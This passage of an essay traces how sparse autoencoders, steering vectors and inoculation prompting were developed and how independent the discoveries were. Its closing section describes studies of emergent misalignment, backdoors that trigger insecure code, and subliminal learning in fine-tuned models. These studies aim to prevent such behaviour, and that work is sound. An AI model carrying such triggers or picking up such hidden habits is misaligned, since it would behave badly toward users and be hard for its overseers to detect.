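The most visible difference in design is that Cunningham's team used tied weights, with one matrix for both detecting and representing features, while Anthropic's team used two separate matrices. Cunningham's team expected the direction that detects a feature to be about the same as the direction that represents it, and one matrix takes half the memory of two. Anthropic's team found that separate matrices help to tell similar features apart. For example, suppose feature A has direction (1, 0), feature B has direction (0.8, 0.6), and only A is active, at strength 5, so the activation is (5, 0). A tied encoder with no offset outputs 5 for A but also 4 for B, even though B is inactive. An untied encoder can use (1, −4/3) to detect A and (0, 5/3) to detect B,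 which gives the correct outputs of 5 and 0.

This choice probably reflects which part of the model each team studied, so it is weak evidence that they developed their methods separately. When Cunningham's team tried MLP layers, many of their features never became active, and they kept more of them active by using two matrices. Anthropic's team also had dead features, and periodically reset each one to match an activation that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

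The teams also reported similar findings. Cunningham's team had GPT-4 describe each feature from examples and GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. On average, the autoencoder's features scored higher on this test than neurons, principal components or random directions, but the advantage nearly disappeared in the last layer. The reconstructions lost much information. When the team replaced one layer of the smaller Pythia model with its reconstruction, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

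Bricken and colleagues' 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One responded mostly to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers had not expected this last distinction and found it only after some investigation.

Both papers fit the description "train a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty on a language model's activations, and interpret its directions as features". Tied weights and resets are refinements that either team could have quickly borrowed. The two papers pass the check for sameness more easily than ActAdd and ITI did.

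### From Toy Models to the two papers

In December 2022, three months after *Toy Models*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They cited Anthropic's results on superposition as their motivation.

They started with artificial data, because nobody knows the true features of a real model. They picked random directions, twice as many as the data had dimensions, and made each artificial activation by adding up a few of them. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations alone and checked whether its dictionary contained the original directions. Their measure was

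MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ).

This score is the average, over all true directions gᵢ, of the cosine similarity between gᵢ and the closest learned direction dⱼ. A score of 1 means that the autoencoder found every true direction. With a suitable penalty, it found nearly all of them, even when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary. Results on the MLP layers of a small language model looked different enough that the team could not say whether the method had worked there.

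The success on artificial data surprised Conjecture's researchers, because they had thought an autoencoder might rebuild the data well and still miss the directions that produced it. They mention that a couple of other researchers working on the problem had not expected it either, which suggests that others were already close. Merton would have called this a multiple in the making that publication cut short. Conjecture published quickly so that others could build on the result in parallel.

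Others did, and most of the steps have dates:

- In January and February 2023 the team did follow-up work on a much smaller language model. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, in *Minor sparse coding update*, list some of its features, including Greek letters, patients in a medical context, and the 9 in dates like 1985. Several others in their random sample looked like mixtures. They shared the slides on 30 April.
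- On 24 May, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) included a research note called "Attacking Superposition with Dictionary Learning", with Trenton Bricken as first author.
- On 2 June, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs posted *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so they released their own. They thanked Sharkey for answering questions, and reported that Bricken had done a replication at Anthropic as well.
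- On 16 June they followed it with *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, which repeated the follow-up work on a slightly larger model.
- In September they and three co-authors published the Pythia results. Sharkey supervised the project and is one of the five authors.
- On 4 October, Anthropic published its paper.

Both 2023 papers therefore build on the same two earlier works. *Toy Models* described the problem and named a family of solutions, and the interim report showed that one of those solutions could work.

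### Three accounts of the same events

People on each side describe how the papers are related with different emphasis. Bricken and colleagues write that interim reports "independently investigated the sparse autoencoder approach in response to Toy Models", and that this work led to the Cunningham paper. A few days after Anthropic published, one of Cunningham's co-authors wrote that both teams had followed the lead of the December report, but that he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. About a year after the report came out, Sharkey said that two parallel works had used its method or a slight modification of it.

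Anthropic says that the interim reports investigated the approach independently, presumably of Anthropic's own experiments. It does not say whether its later paper was independent of those reports. Independence can hold in only one direction, as when one group works alone and publishes, and another group then reads the result. Anthropic's statement therefore need not conflict with the others' apparent denials of independence.

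Elsewhere in the paper, Anthropic's team calls its autoencoder similar to Sharkey's and says that Sharkey and colleagues "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", while Anthropic was exploring it as one of several approaches. The team had also tried to train models without superposition, but gave up after finding that neurons could still respond to several things even when only one neuron was active at a time. It tried classic dictionary-learning algorithms too, but preferred the autoencoder, partly because it could handle billions of activations and partly because a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot access.

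The three accounts are compatible, except perhaps on how far Anthropic's team had got when the interim report reached them. Conjecture's team thanked Bricken for comments in the acknowledgements, so Bricken must have known the results by December 2022. According to the list of contributions in Anthropic's paper, Bricken was also the first to implement sparse autoencoders there and argued for using them.

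The idea may well have gone from Conjecture to Anthropic through Bricken, but influence also ran the other way. Conjecture's report has an appendix on an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues, that autoencoders trained to remove noise from data learn sparse features. Someone with that background might have proposed the method at Anthropic without seeing the draft. A dated message or experiment log from autumn 2022 would settle the question. Without one, we can safely say only that Anthropic's team knew of Conjecture's result long before publishing, and that at least one member had reproduced it.

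### An earlier route through word vectors

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the best candidate for a separate route. It appeared in March 2021, eighteen months before *Toy Models*, and applied sparse coding to BERT, Google's twelve-layer language model. Yun's team built on other researchers' finding that the word vector for "apple" is roughly a weighted sum of directions for meanings such as fruit, dessert and mobile technology. They guessed that the activations inside a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, would break down in the same way.

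They collected activations from all twelve layers and learned a single dictionary for them. To find the feature strengths α for an activation x, given a dictionary Φ, they solved

minimise ½‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁, with no strength below zero.

The later autoencoders use the same loss, apart from the factor of ½, but find the strengths differently. Yun's team ran an optimisation algorithm for up to 1,000 steps on each batch of activations to find the strengths, then adjusted the dictionary slightly, and repeated this 200,000 times. A sparse autoencoder instead computes the strengths with one multiplication by the encoder matrix, which is less exact but much faster.

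Yun and colleagues found features at several levels of complexity. Over the first four layers, one became specific to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". At layer 4, a simple classifier using only this feature's strength identified the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained for the task. Another feature responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples were unit conversions at layer 6, but 64.5% were at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. A third responded to repeated passages, regardless of their content.

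These results look a lot like those of 2023, so dictionary learning on transformers may be a true multiple. The later citations suggest that Conjecture's interim report did not draw on the work of Yun's team. Elhage and colleagues do not cite the 2021 paper, and Conjecture's report doesn't mention it. The researchers at Conjecture could have read the paper and forgotten to cite it, but they probably hadn't seen it, because their own attempt on a real language model had given unclear results and they had good reason to mention a successful one.

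By autumn 2023 both teams knew about Yun's work. Cunningham and colleagues call their approach similar to Yun's. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic include Yun's work in their history of the method, but say it found an "undercomplete" set of features, meaning fewer directions than dimensions. Yun's team describe their dictionary as typically overcomplete, with more directions than dimensions. Bricken's team don't explain the discrepancy, though perhaps they were thinking of how one dictionary had to serve twelve layers. The label matters for credit because a solution to superposition requires an overcomplete dictionary.

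So the two routes seem separate from 2021 to 2022, but they share an older source. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding as a model of how the brain's visual system represents images. Elhage's team, Conjecture and Cunningham's team all cite that work, and Olshausen co-authored the 2021 paper. There may also be a more personal link. Bricken and co-authors (2023) listed Olshausen's research centre in Berkeley as one of their affiliations in a paper on sparse representations, and Olshausen commented on Anthropic's paper before it came out.

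The number of independent discoveries also depends on how we describe the discovery, as it did with steering vectors. If the discovery is dictionary learning on a transformer's activations, Yun's team made it first and Conjecture most likely rediscovered it. If the discovery has to involve a sparse autoencoder, Yun's team didn't make it, although others had already used sparse autoencoders on word vectors. The broader description seems better for judging whether *Toy Models* was needed, because Yun's team found interpretable features in a real language model without any theory of superposition.

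### Four grades of independence

Independence can be graded on four levels, according to how much of one group's work would have survived if the other group had never existed. A yes-or-no verdict is less useful because it would treat Yun's team and Anthropic's team alike, since both share a source with Conjecture.

| Grade | What one group got from the other | Typical traces | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
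| No contact | Nothing, directly or through a recent shared source | No common citations specific to the method, no common names in the thanks | Seki and Bernoulli |
| Shared ancestor | Nothing directly, but both used the same earlier work | Both cite that work as a motivation or a source of the method | Yun's team and Conjecture |
| Shared drafts | Unpublished results or advice | Thanks for comments, private replications | Conjecture and Anthropic |
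| Direct reuse | The method itself | "Building on", public replications, shared code or authors | Conjecture and Cunningham's team |

If two groups had no contact, or only drew on the same earlier work, either group's work would have gone ahead without the other. A group that directly reused the other's work might not have done its own without it. Shared drafts are harder to judge, because a comment on a draft can change a footnote or supply the central idea.

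For that reason the date of the contact matters as much as its kind. Contact counts against independence only if

date of contact < date when the receiving group settled on the method.

Cunningham's team and Anthropic's team read each other's drafts, but the papers were finished or nearly finished by then, too late for comments to supply the method. Adam Jermyn, a core author at Anthropic, gave feedback on earlier versions of the Cunningham paper, and Cunningham and three of his co-authors commented on Anthropic's. Anthropic had already written publicly about dictionary learning in May, and Cunningham's team had been replicating Conjecture's work since early June at the latest. For the method itself, the two teams' grade is therefore "shared ancestor".

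Conjecture and Anthropic are harder to grade. They were in contact by December 2022, and the first clear public sign we have of Anthropic's dictionary-learning work is from May 2023. Anthropic must have settled on autoencoders before then, but nobody outside the company knows how long before. I have graded the pair as at least "shared drafts", and Bricken's replication may justify moving it to "direct reuse".

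Each kind of trace can mislead. Acknowledgements show that people were in contact, but seldom when or about what. Sid Black, for example, gave feedback on both *Toy Models* and the interim report, but there is no record of what Black told either team. The same problem arose with Olah and Nanda in the case of steering vectors, which is why ActAdd and ITI are classed under a shared ancestor with some doubt.

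The place where a paper cites earlier work helps show whether that work influenced it. Cunningham and colleagues write "Building on Sharkey et al." just before they describe their method, which directly acknowledges influence. A citation in a list of related work, such as the ITI paper's citation of the ActAdd post, is weaker evidence. Shared vocabulary is weaker still. Yun's team used the phrase "linear superposition" in the title of their 2021 paper, but there it is the ordinary mathematical term for a weighted sum.

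Version histories and dated posts can show the order of events and sometimes reveal an inherited mistake. Conjecture's team divided the L1 penalty by the number of features in the dictionary, so the penalty on each feature became weaker as the dictionary grew. Sharkey later called this a silly choice and recalled that Logan Riggs had spotted it while working on the Cunningham paper. People find a mistake like that by running someone else's method. The L1 penalty itself isn't evidence of borrowing, because it is standard in sparse coding and Yun's team used it too.

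With these grades, the two papers of autumn 2023 count as one discovery that two teams developed further. The commenter was right that neither paper was critical, because researchers would still have had Cunningham's paper without Anthropic's October paper, and vice versa. But this doesn't show that the field could have done without Conjecture's report or *Toy Models*, because both teams drew on those two earlier works. For the same reason, the few weeks between the papers are weak evidence of how long anyone would have waited for the method.

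### Whether agreement confirms the method

People naturally trust a method more when two teams get it to work. Cunningham's co-author described the two projects as a form of replication, and Bricken and colleagues were excited to see so many corroborating findings. But the agreement justifies less trust if both teams could have gone wrong in the same way.

Suppose that a sound method passes a team's tests 90% of the time and an unsound one passes 30% of the time. If two teams' errors are independent, two passes favour soundness by

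(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.3) = 9 to 1.

If both teams use the same flawed test, the second pass adds no evidence, and the ratio stays at 0.9/0.3, or 3 to 1. These percentages are invented, but the point holds for any others.

The two teams shared several possible sources of error. Both trained their autoencoders on activations from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Both also used the L1 penalty, which can lead to the wrong features. In the soup example, rebuilding (7, 1) from praise and soup takes a total strength of 10. If the dictionary had a spare direction, it could hold a single feature for "lovely soup", pointing along (7, 1), with a strength of √50, or about 7.1. This would have a lower penalty, although praise and soup are the better explanation. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics. They thought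 that the model probably does make some of these distinctions, but acknowledged that the penalty might be causing the autoencoder to make too many.

Both teams also relied heavily on whether people or language models could make sense of the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues tested how much that proves by training autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The features got automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained models, so some of the structure evidently comes from the input text. The features of trained models may still be meaningful, but a good score can't show that a model learned them. Anthropic's team had recognized this problem in 2023 and used models with shuffled weights as a baseline.

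Conjecture's team proposed checking whether dictionaries from separate training runs agree, reasoning that a dictionary has many ways to be wrong but "only one way to be right". In a related test, Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models from different random starting points and looked for each feature's closest match in the other model. The results were encouraging, with a median correlation of 0.72 for features, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

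In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found much less agreement at a larger scale. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The runs shared about 30% of their features. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active. They concluded that a dictionary should be treated as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses.

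Recurrence does not guarantee that a feature is real, either. Neel Nanda replicated Anthropic's main results on a different one-layer model and found that more than half of the features were extremely rare, and that nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction. The direction appeared again with different random seeds, so Nanda took it to be a true fact about the model, though he could not interpret it. Anthropic's team had also found a cluster of very rare features, but thought it was an artefact of training the autoencoder. Such an artefact would also recur if everyone used the same training procedure.

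Interventions are better evidence than agreement because they test whether the model uses a feature. Cunningham's team gave Pythia sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and edited its activations to make it respond as if Bob were Vanessa. They needed to change fewer autoencoder features than principal components to get the same effect. The experiment covers only one simple task, but its result could easily have gone the other way.

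Sparse autoencoders have since done less well in tests against simpler tools. In *AxBench*, they were not competitive at detecting concepts or steering towards them, and the difference between averages did better at detection. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving the method lower priority after simple probes beat it at recognising harmful requests. Anthropic has kept using it. Its February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes autoencoder features related to emotion that were active when the model kept switching between two answers. Such uses require less of a dictionary than Conjecture's team had hoped for in 2022, because a feature can point investigators to something worth checking even if another training run would have divided the activations differently.

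## Recording what training each group had and where its ideas came from

The autoencoder teams drew on the same earlier papers, and may also have drawn on the same discipline, neuroscience. Sparse coding came out of research on vision in the brain, and several of the people who applied it to language models had studied the brain. A funder would want to know whether the teams got people from neuroscience or only ideas, because hiring a neuroscientist is a bigger step than giving an engineer a neuroscience paper to read.

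Each group therefore needs two lists. The first records each author's training, meaning the field they studied or worked in before the discovery. The second records the concepts and techniques the group took from another field's literature.

### Filling in the two lists

1. Write down every author, and what each one did if the paper gives this.
2. Find each author's degrees and earlier projects in a CV, thesis or personal page. Stop at the date when the group settled on the method.
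3. Go through the paper separately and write down each outside idea, its field, and whether it appears in the method, the motivation or the review of related work.
4. For each idea, ask which step of the method would be different without it.

Personal pages are useful for recording degrees but don't reliably show who had an idea first. On its *Alex Turner* page, MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, credits one of Turner's projects there with introducing steering vectors. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) lists proposing steering vectors among Subramani's own contributions. Each claim can be defended, depending on how specifically the idea is described, so neither page can settle who had it first.

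The two lists often differ because people borrow ideas from fields they never studied and leave much of their own training unused in a new project. Turner's earlier work included theorems about why AI agents might seek power, and ActAdd uses none of that mathematics. But an interest in agents led to the maze-solving networks on which Turner's group first tried adding vectors. Training can therefore determine how a group reaches a method without appearing in the method, and the fourth step would not reveal that influence.

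### The steering groups

AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, introduced Turner as a graduate student at Oregon State University who studied agents through the range of goals they can achieve. Subramani's own page lists two years at startups working on language, vision and speech, followed by nearly two and a half years of language research at the Allen Institute for AI with Matt Peters, a co-author of the 2022 paper. Three of the five ITI authors, Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Hanspeter Pfister, are best known for data visualisation. Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks, RepE's first and last authors, work on machine learning safety.

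| Method | Training of the main authors | Outside ideas the team credits | What the ideas contributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence vectors (2022) | Natural language processing | Vector arithmetic | The step from one sentence to a sentiment |
| ActAdd | Alignment, reinforcement learning agents | Word vectors, smile vectors | Precedents for the subtraction |
| ITI | Data visualisation, computer science | Perturbing activations (PPLM), image style transfer | Precedents for the shift |
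| RepE | Machine learning safety | A population-level view of the brain | Mostly vocabulary and motivation |

All four groups had worked with neural networks for years, and most of their outside ideas came from neighbouring parts of machine learning, although the second column makes this look like a discovery from four disciplines.

An author's last few projects are usually a better guide to their background than the name of their field. "Data visualisation" is an especially misleading label for the ITI team, because in 2018 Wattenberg and Viégas co-authored a paper, led by Been Kim, that used a linear classifier to find the direction of a concept such as stripes in an image model's activations. ITI's probes do much the same for truth in a language model.

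### RepE and the two views of the brain

Of the steering papers, RepE draws most explicitly on another discipline. Zou and colleagues take from David Barack and John Krakauer (2021) a distinction between two ways of explaining thought. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, is that cognition comes from connections between individual neurons in circuits. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, is that it comes from patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. Researchers who hold the Hopfieldian view treat each pattern as a point in a space and study that space, largely ignoring the connections between neurons.

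In the two-number model of soup and hotels, a neuron-level researcher would ask what makes the first number rise and find no single answer, because it responds to both soup and praise. A population-level researcher would look at both numbers together and find that praise always adds (3, 4).

Zou and colleagues match research on circuits in neural networks to the Sherringtonian view. They say the Hopfieldian view "currently has no analogue in machine learning" and present RepE as its counterpart. This is an overstatement, since their own review of related work cites Geoffrey Hinton's 1984 work on distributed representations, the arithmetic of word vectors, and the 2018 paper on concept directions. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of research on the internals of language models, also lists the geometry of representations among the main topics that language researchers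 were already studying.

We can test whether neuroscience shaped the algorithm by restating it without the neuroscience terms. The team calls its method Linear Artificial Tomography, by analogy with brain scanning. The steps are writing the prompts ("designing stimulus and task"), recording the activations ("collecting neural activity") and finding the direction ("constructing a linear model"). The team usually records activations at the last token because language models train by predicting the next one. It says that a probe, a difference between averages or a clustering method could replace principal components.

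Nothing in the recipe changes when the brain vocabulary goes. Turner's team had also been following much the same steps since the spring.

The neuroscience could have mattered more in the team's plan for evaluating directions, which has four kinds of experiment. Researchers can check whether a direction correlates with the concept, push the activations along it, remove it and measure what the model loses, or remove it and then restore it. Zou and colleagues compare removal to lesion studies in neuroscience and restoration to rescue experiments in genetics, but in practice they relied mainly on the first two kinds of experiment. Removal also had a precedent in language research. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues deleted directions from a model's activations and measured the damage, and RepE cites their work.

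The neuroscience seems to have shaped how the team explained RepE much more than how RepE works. It may also have helped persuade the team to start the project, but the finished algorithm wouldn't show that. One of the 21 authors, Sanmi Koyejo, had published on decoding mental processes from brain scans, so the influence might have come through a colleague as well as through reading.

### The sparse autoencoder groups

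| Team | People from or close to neuroscience | Others | Main imported ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yun's team (2021) | Bruno Olshausen | Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and Yann LeCun, machine learning | Sparse coding, dictionary learning on word vectors |
| Conjecture (2022) | Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge | Dan Braun, engineering | Sparse coding |
| Cunningham's team (2023) | Sharkey, as supervisor | Four co-authors | Sparse coding, through Conjecture |
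| Anthropic (2023) | Trenton Bricken | 24 co-authors, including Adam Jermyn, a former astrophysicist | Sparse coding |

Every team included someone from neuroscience or close to it. Olshausen, the co-inventor of sparse coding, is the clearest case. According to his *NIH biosketch*, he is a professor of neuroscience and has directed Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience since 2005.

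Sharkey's CV (2021) lists a more varied history, including a neuroscience degree from Cambridge, some medical training, consultancy for the World Health Organization and a master's course in Zurich on neural computation. The Zurich thesis modelled rhythms in the visual cortex using a network trained to represent natural scenes. Olshausen and David Field originally developed sparse coding for the same kind of input.

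But an earlier dissertation, for a master's in data analytics at Glasgow, may have been equally good preparation. In it Sharkey used non-negative matrix factorisation to separate patterns of mutation in simulated cancer genomes. This technique is closely related to dictionary learning because it rebuilds each data point as a weighted sum of shared patterns, with no negative weights. If we listed only "neuroscience" as Sharkey's training, we would credit it with something that may have come from another field.

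Millidge's doctorate applied a theory of the brain to machine learning, so two of Conjecture's three authors had a background in the subject.

*Towards Monosemanticity* is the fourth chapter of Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025). Bricken writes in the thesis that the chapter's method "builds directly on" sparse coding from research into how the brain represents images. This is direct testimony about the source of the idea, but Bricken wrote it later, in a thesis about the convergence of brains and AI.

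According to Bricken's CV, Bricken worked with Olshausen at the Redwood Center from September 2022 to January 2023, then joined Anthropic that month. Conjecture's report came out in December 2022, so Anthropic's first sparse autoencoder, which Bricken implemented, probably came later.

The four teams therefore had fewer separate connections to neuroscience than the table suggests, and they differ less in training than in who employed them. Sharkey accounts for two of the connections. Olshausen co-authored the 2021 paper and hosted Bricken shortly before the Anthropic work.

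Finding a neuroscientist in every team is less remarkable when the teams are large. If a share p of researchers in the area have some background in neuroscience, a team of n people picked at random includes at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each author has a 10% chance of having the training in question, which is a guess. The chance that at least one author has it is then 27% for Conjecture's three authors, 34% for Yun's four, and 93% for Anthropic's 25. Bricken's presence on the Anthropic paper is therefore almost no evidence that the training mattered. The researchers' roles are much more informative. Bricken was the first author and wrote the first implementation, Sharkey led the work at Conjecture, and Olshausen had helped to invent the technique.

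### Common mistakes in the coding

The easiest mistake is to classify people by department. Olshausen's professorship is partly in a school of optometry, and Bricken's doctorate is from a department of systems biology. Subramani, previously at the Allen Institute, is now a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. That is also one of Zou's affiliations, so current web pages could wrongly suggest that sentence vectors and RepE came from the same place.

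Looking only at the lead authors is also risky. Saphra and Wiegreffe do this when they sort papers into research communities by the lead authors' networks and route into the field. This is reasonable for describing a community, but it would classify the 2021 dictionary-learning paper by Yun and colleagues as pure machine learning, because Olshausen is listed third of four. Counting every author equally has the opposite fault, as the 93% shows. The best remedy is to record what each person did.

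Citations can mislead when they are added late, as the ITI paper's citation of the ActAdd post may have been. Similarly, Anthropic's discussion of Yun's team shows only that someone at Anthropic had read about the team's work by October 2023. Without earlier evidence, that work does not belong on the list of imported ideas.

The hardest mistake to detect is overlooking a source that nobody cites. An idea can become so familiar that people use it without naming its source and eventually forget that it had one, which Merton called obliteration by incorporation. Few papers that use principal components cite Karl Pearson, who introduced them in 1901. People can also credit a famous intermediary instead of the original source. For example, they usually credit word-vector arithmetic to Mikolov's 2013 work, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace such methods to research on word meaning from 2009 to 2012.

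Tracing every idea back to its earliest source would make the list of imported ideas useless. Artificial neural networks began in the 1940s as models of brain cells, so every group in both tables would count as importing something from neuroscience. A workable cut-off is to count only ideas that a machine learning student of the time would have been unlikely to meet in an ordinary course.

Sparse coding is a borderline case under this rule. The idea came from neuroscience, but by 2022 a person could learn it without reading a neuroscience journal. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues' widely used textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) covers both sparse coding and sparse autoencoders, and Bricken mentions in his thesis that he read it in an independent study. So even with Bricken's testimony, it is hard to say which field Anthropic's team took the idea from.

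### The dispute over rediscovery

Some researchers think the mechanistic interpretability community as a whole has overlooked earlier sources. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, and Anthropic's work on superposition comes from this tradition.

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how two communities came to study the same models. Language researchers had been studying the internals of neural networks since at least 2016, and had a dedicated workshop from 2018. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish work on image models from methods that highlight the important pixels in a picture. When the mechanistic interpretability group turned to language models in 2021, language researchers were already studying them.

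The two groups read and published in different places. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic research appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, where many language researchers never saw it. Newcomers to mechanistic work often learned from guides that covered language models only from 2021 or 2022 onward. Some of the neglect of language research predated this split. At a leading machine learning conference in 2020, papers citing the main computer vision conference outnumbered those citing any computational linguistics conference by more than three to one.

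When the groups did meet, language researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their tools. Yonatan Belinkov, who had written a review of probing, welcomed the RepE paper but said that it "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics". RepE does cite Belinkov's review and several related papers, but a paper can cite work without engaging with it. Authors also often revise a preprint in the days after posting it, so we would have to compare versions to see what Belinkov was objecting to.

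The charge is stronger for activation patching, a technique that copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones matter. A popular 2022 guide credited it to a paper from that year, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. They also note that language researchers had long been interested in sparse encodings, with papers going back to 2018.

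In 2023, some people within AI safety made similar complaints about their own community. They pointed out that other deep-learning researchers had studied superposition for a decade under the name "entanglement". Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had already used the word "superposition" in 2016 for the way a word's vector combines its different senses.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, reports that mechanistic researchers answered this criticism by saying their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. In the online discussion of the 2023 criticism, one commenter doubted that any older paper on entanglement had made the same points as Anthropic's paper with similar experiments. Others thought a new framing can be productive, and that two groups often use different names for the same idea without much harm.

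Another exchange shows that a missing citation does not prove a group was unaware of earlier work. A commenter suggested that the developers of causal scrubbing, a way of testing explanations of how a neural network works, had overlooked closely related work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. One of the developers replied that they had known that work well, considered it different in important ways, and forgotten to cite it.

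I think the critics are right about the reading habits and about activation patching, where the older technique was the same operation. Their case is weaker when it relies on a shared concept. Merton called the opposite of obliteration "adumbrationism", which is the habit of finding a new idea in old texts that did not contain it. "Entanglement" and "superposition" both describe features that share neurons, but *Toy Models* also showed when a network would start to store more features than it has dimensions, and how it would arrange them. To call that a rediscovery, a critic would need an earlier paper with the same result. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves say that the mechanistic work on pairs of attention heads went beyond earlier studies of single heads, and they credit the newcomers with the field's popularity.

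Because researchers ignored the older literature, one of its warnings had to be repeated. In 2018 language researchers found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and they learned to compare against random baselines. Seven years later Thomas Heap and colleagues gave a similar warning about sparse autoencoders, though Anthropic's team had already taken a similar precaution.

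The communities have since become harder to tell apart. *Mechanistic?* describes language researchers adopting the newcomers' label, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) uses the label in a deliberately broad sense that includes earlier and parallel work on language and vision. The word "mechanistic" in a recent paper is therefore a poor guide to an author's training.

### Separate reading and independence

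If two communities really did not read each other's work, their rediscoveries are better evidence of independence than two similar papers from the same forum. For instance, it is more plausible that Conjecture reached dictionary learning on transformers without knowing of the 2021 paper because that paper came from a separate community, language research.

Although the two teams read different work, they still shared older sources such as word vectors and sparse coding. We also can't tell from their reading whom they talked to. In autumn 2022 Bricken was working with Olshausen, a co-author of the 2021 paper, and by December Bricken had commented on Conjecture's draft. Two people therefore linked Yun's team to Conjecture, though neither group's published work points to the link. Nothing shows that news of the 2021 results reached Conjecture this way, and Conjecture's silence about them suggests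 that it didn't. I would still grade the two teams as having a shared ancestor, but with less confidence than their citations alone would justify.

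## Running the checks on a recent case: inoculation prompting

For steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, we had to infer from citations and acknowledgements what each group knew about the other. Some of the checks are easier for inoculation prompting, because two groups published the method together in October 2025 and explained how that came about. The method is for developers who want to fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) when the examples contain a habit that the model should not learn.

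Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrate it with a harmless habit, speaking Spanish:

1. Take short maths questions and rewrite the answers so that they are all in Spanish and all in capital letters.
2. Put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." before every question.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples as usual.
4. Remove the instruction and ask the model ordinary questions on other subjects.

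If developers skip the second step, the model answers the new questions in capitalised Spanish. When the team included it, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 almost never answered in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals, although it had seen no capitalised English during fine-tuning. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 75% of its answers were in capitalised English. When they inoculated against capitals instead, 96% were in ordinary lower-case Spanish. Both figures come from tests in which the model was also told to be concise. Without that instruction, the share of answers in capitalised English fell from 75% to 35%.

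The usual explanation is that training changes a model most where it predicts the examples badly. A model that has just read "You always speak in Spanish." already expects Spanish. It has little to learn from the language of the answers, but it still has to learn the capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a different paper with the same main title, put this into a formula:

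change in the trait = k · (T* − Tₛ)

Here T* is how strongly the training examples show the trait, and Tₛ is how strongly the untrained model shows it when given the instruction. The factor k is the share of the training effect that remains after the instruction is removed.

Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 100, the untrained model scores 10 for flattery, the examples score 80, and k is 0.9. If an instruction brings the untrained model up to 70, training raises its score without the instruction by 0.9 × (80 − 70) = 9, so it scores 19 once the instruction is removed. If the instruction only brings the model up to 30, training raises the score by 45, to 55. By this formula, the best instructions are therefore those that bring out the bad habit as strongly as possible.

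It also predicts a side effect. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated a model against playfulness while trying to teach it empathy, the model learned neither. The instruction to be playful had already made the model's answers more empathetic, so there was less empathy left to learn.

### Two papers on one day

Tan's team mostly studied how bad behaviour spreads. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as code with security holes, starts to behave badly in general. Tan's team added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The general misbehaviour nearly disappeared, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

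They also tried the method on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. Half of their 12,000 coding examples contained a trigger and an insecure answer. An instruction describing an assistant that turns evil when it sees "an unusual token" prevented most of the bad behaviour, even without naming the trigger. An instruction that just called the assistant evil was much less effective.

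Their third problem was subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time. After training on lists of numbers from a copy instructed to love owls, it did so 25% of the time. Instructions that mentioned owls, even one to hate them, prevented the increase, but an instruction to love birds did not. This doesn't quite fit the explanation above, since an instruction to hate owls should not lead a model to expect a love of them. Tan and colleagues suspect that the word "owl" itself made the difference.

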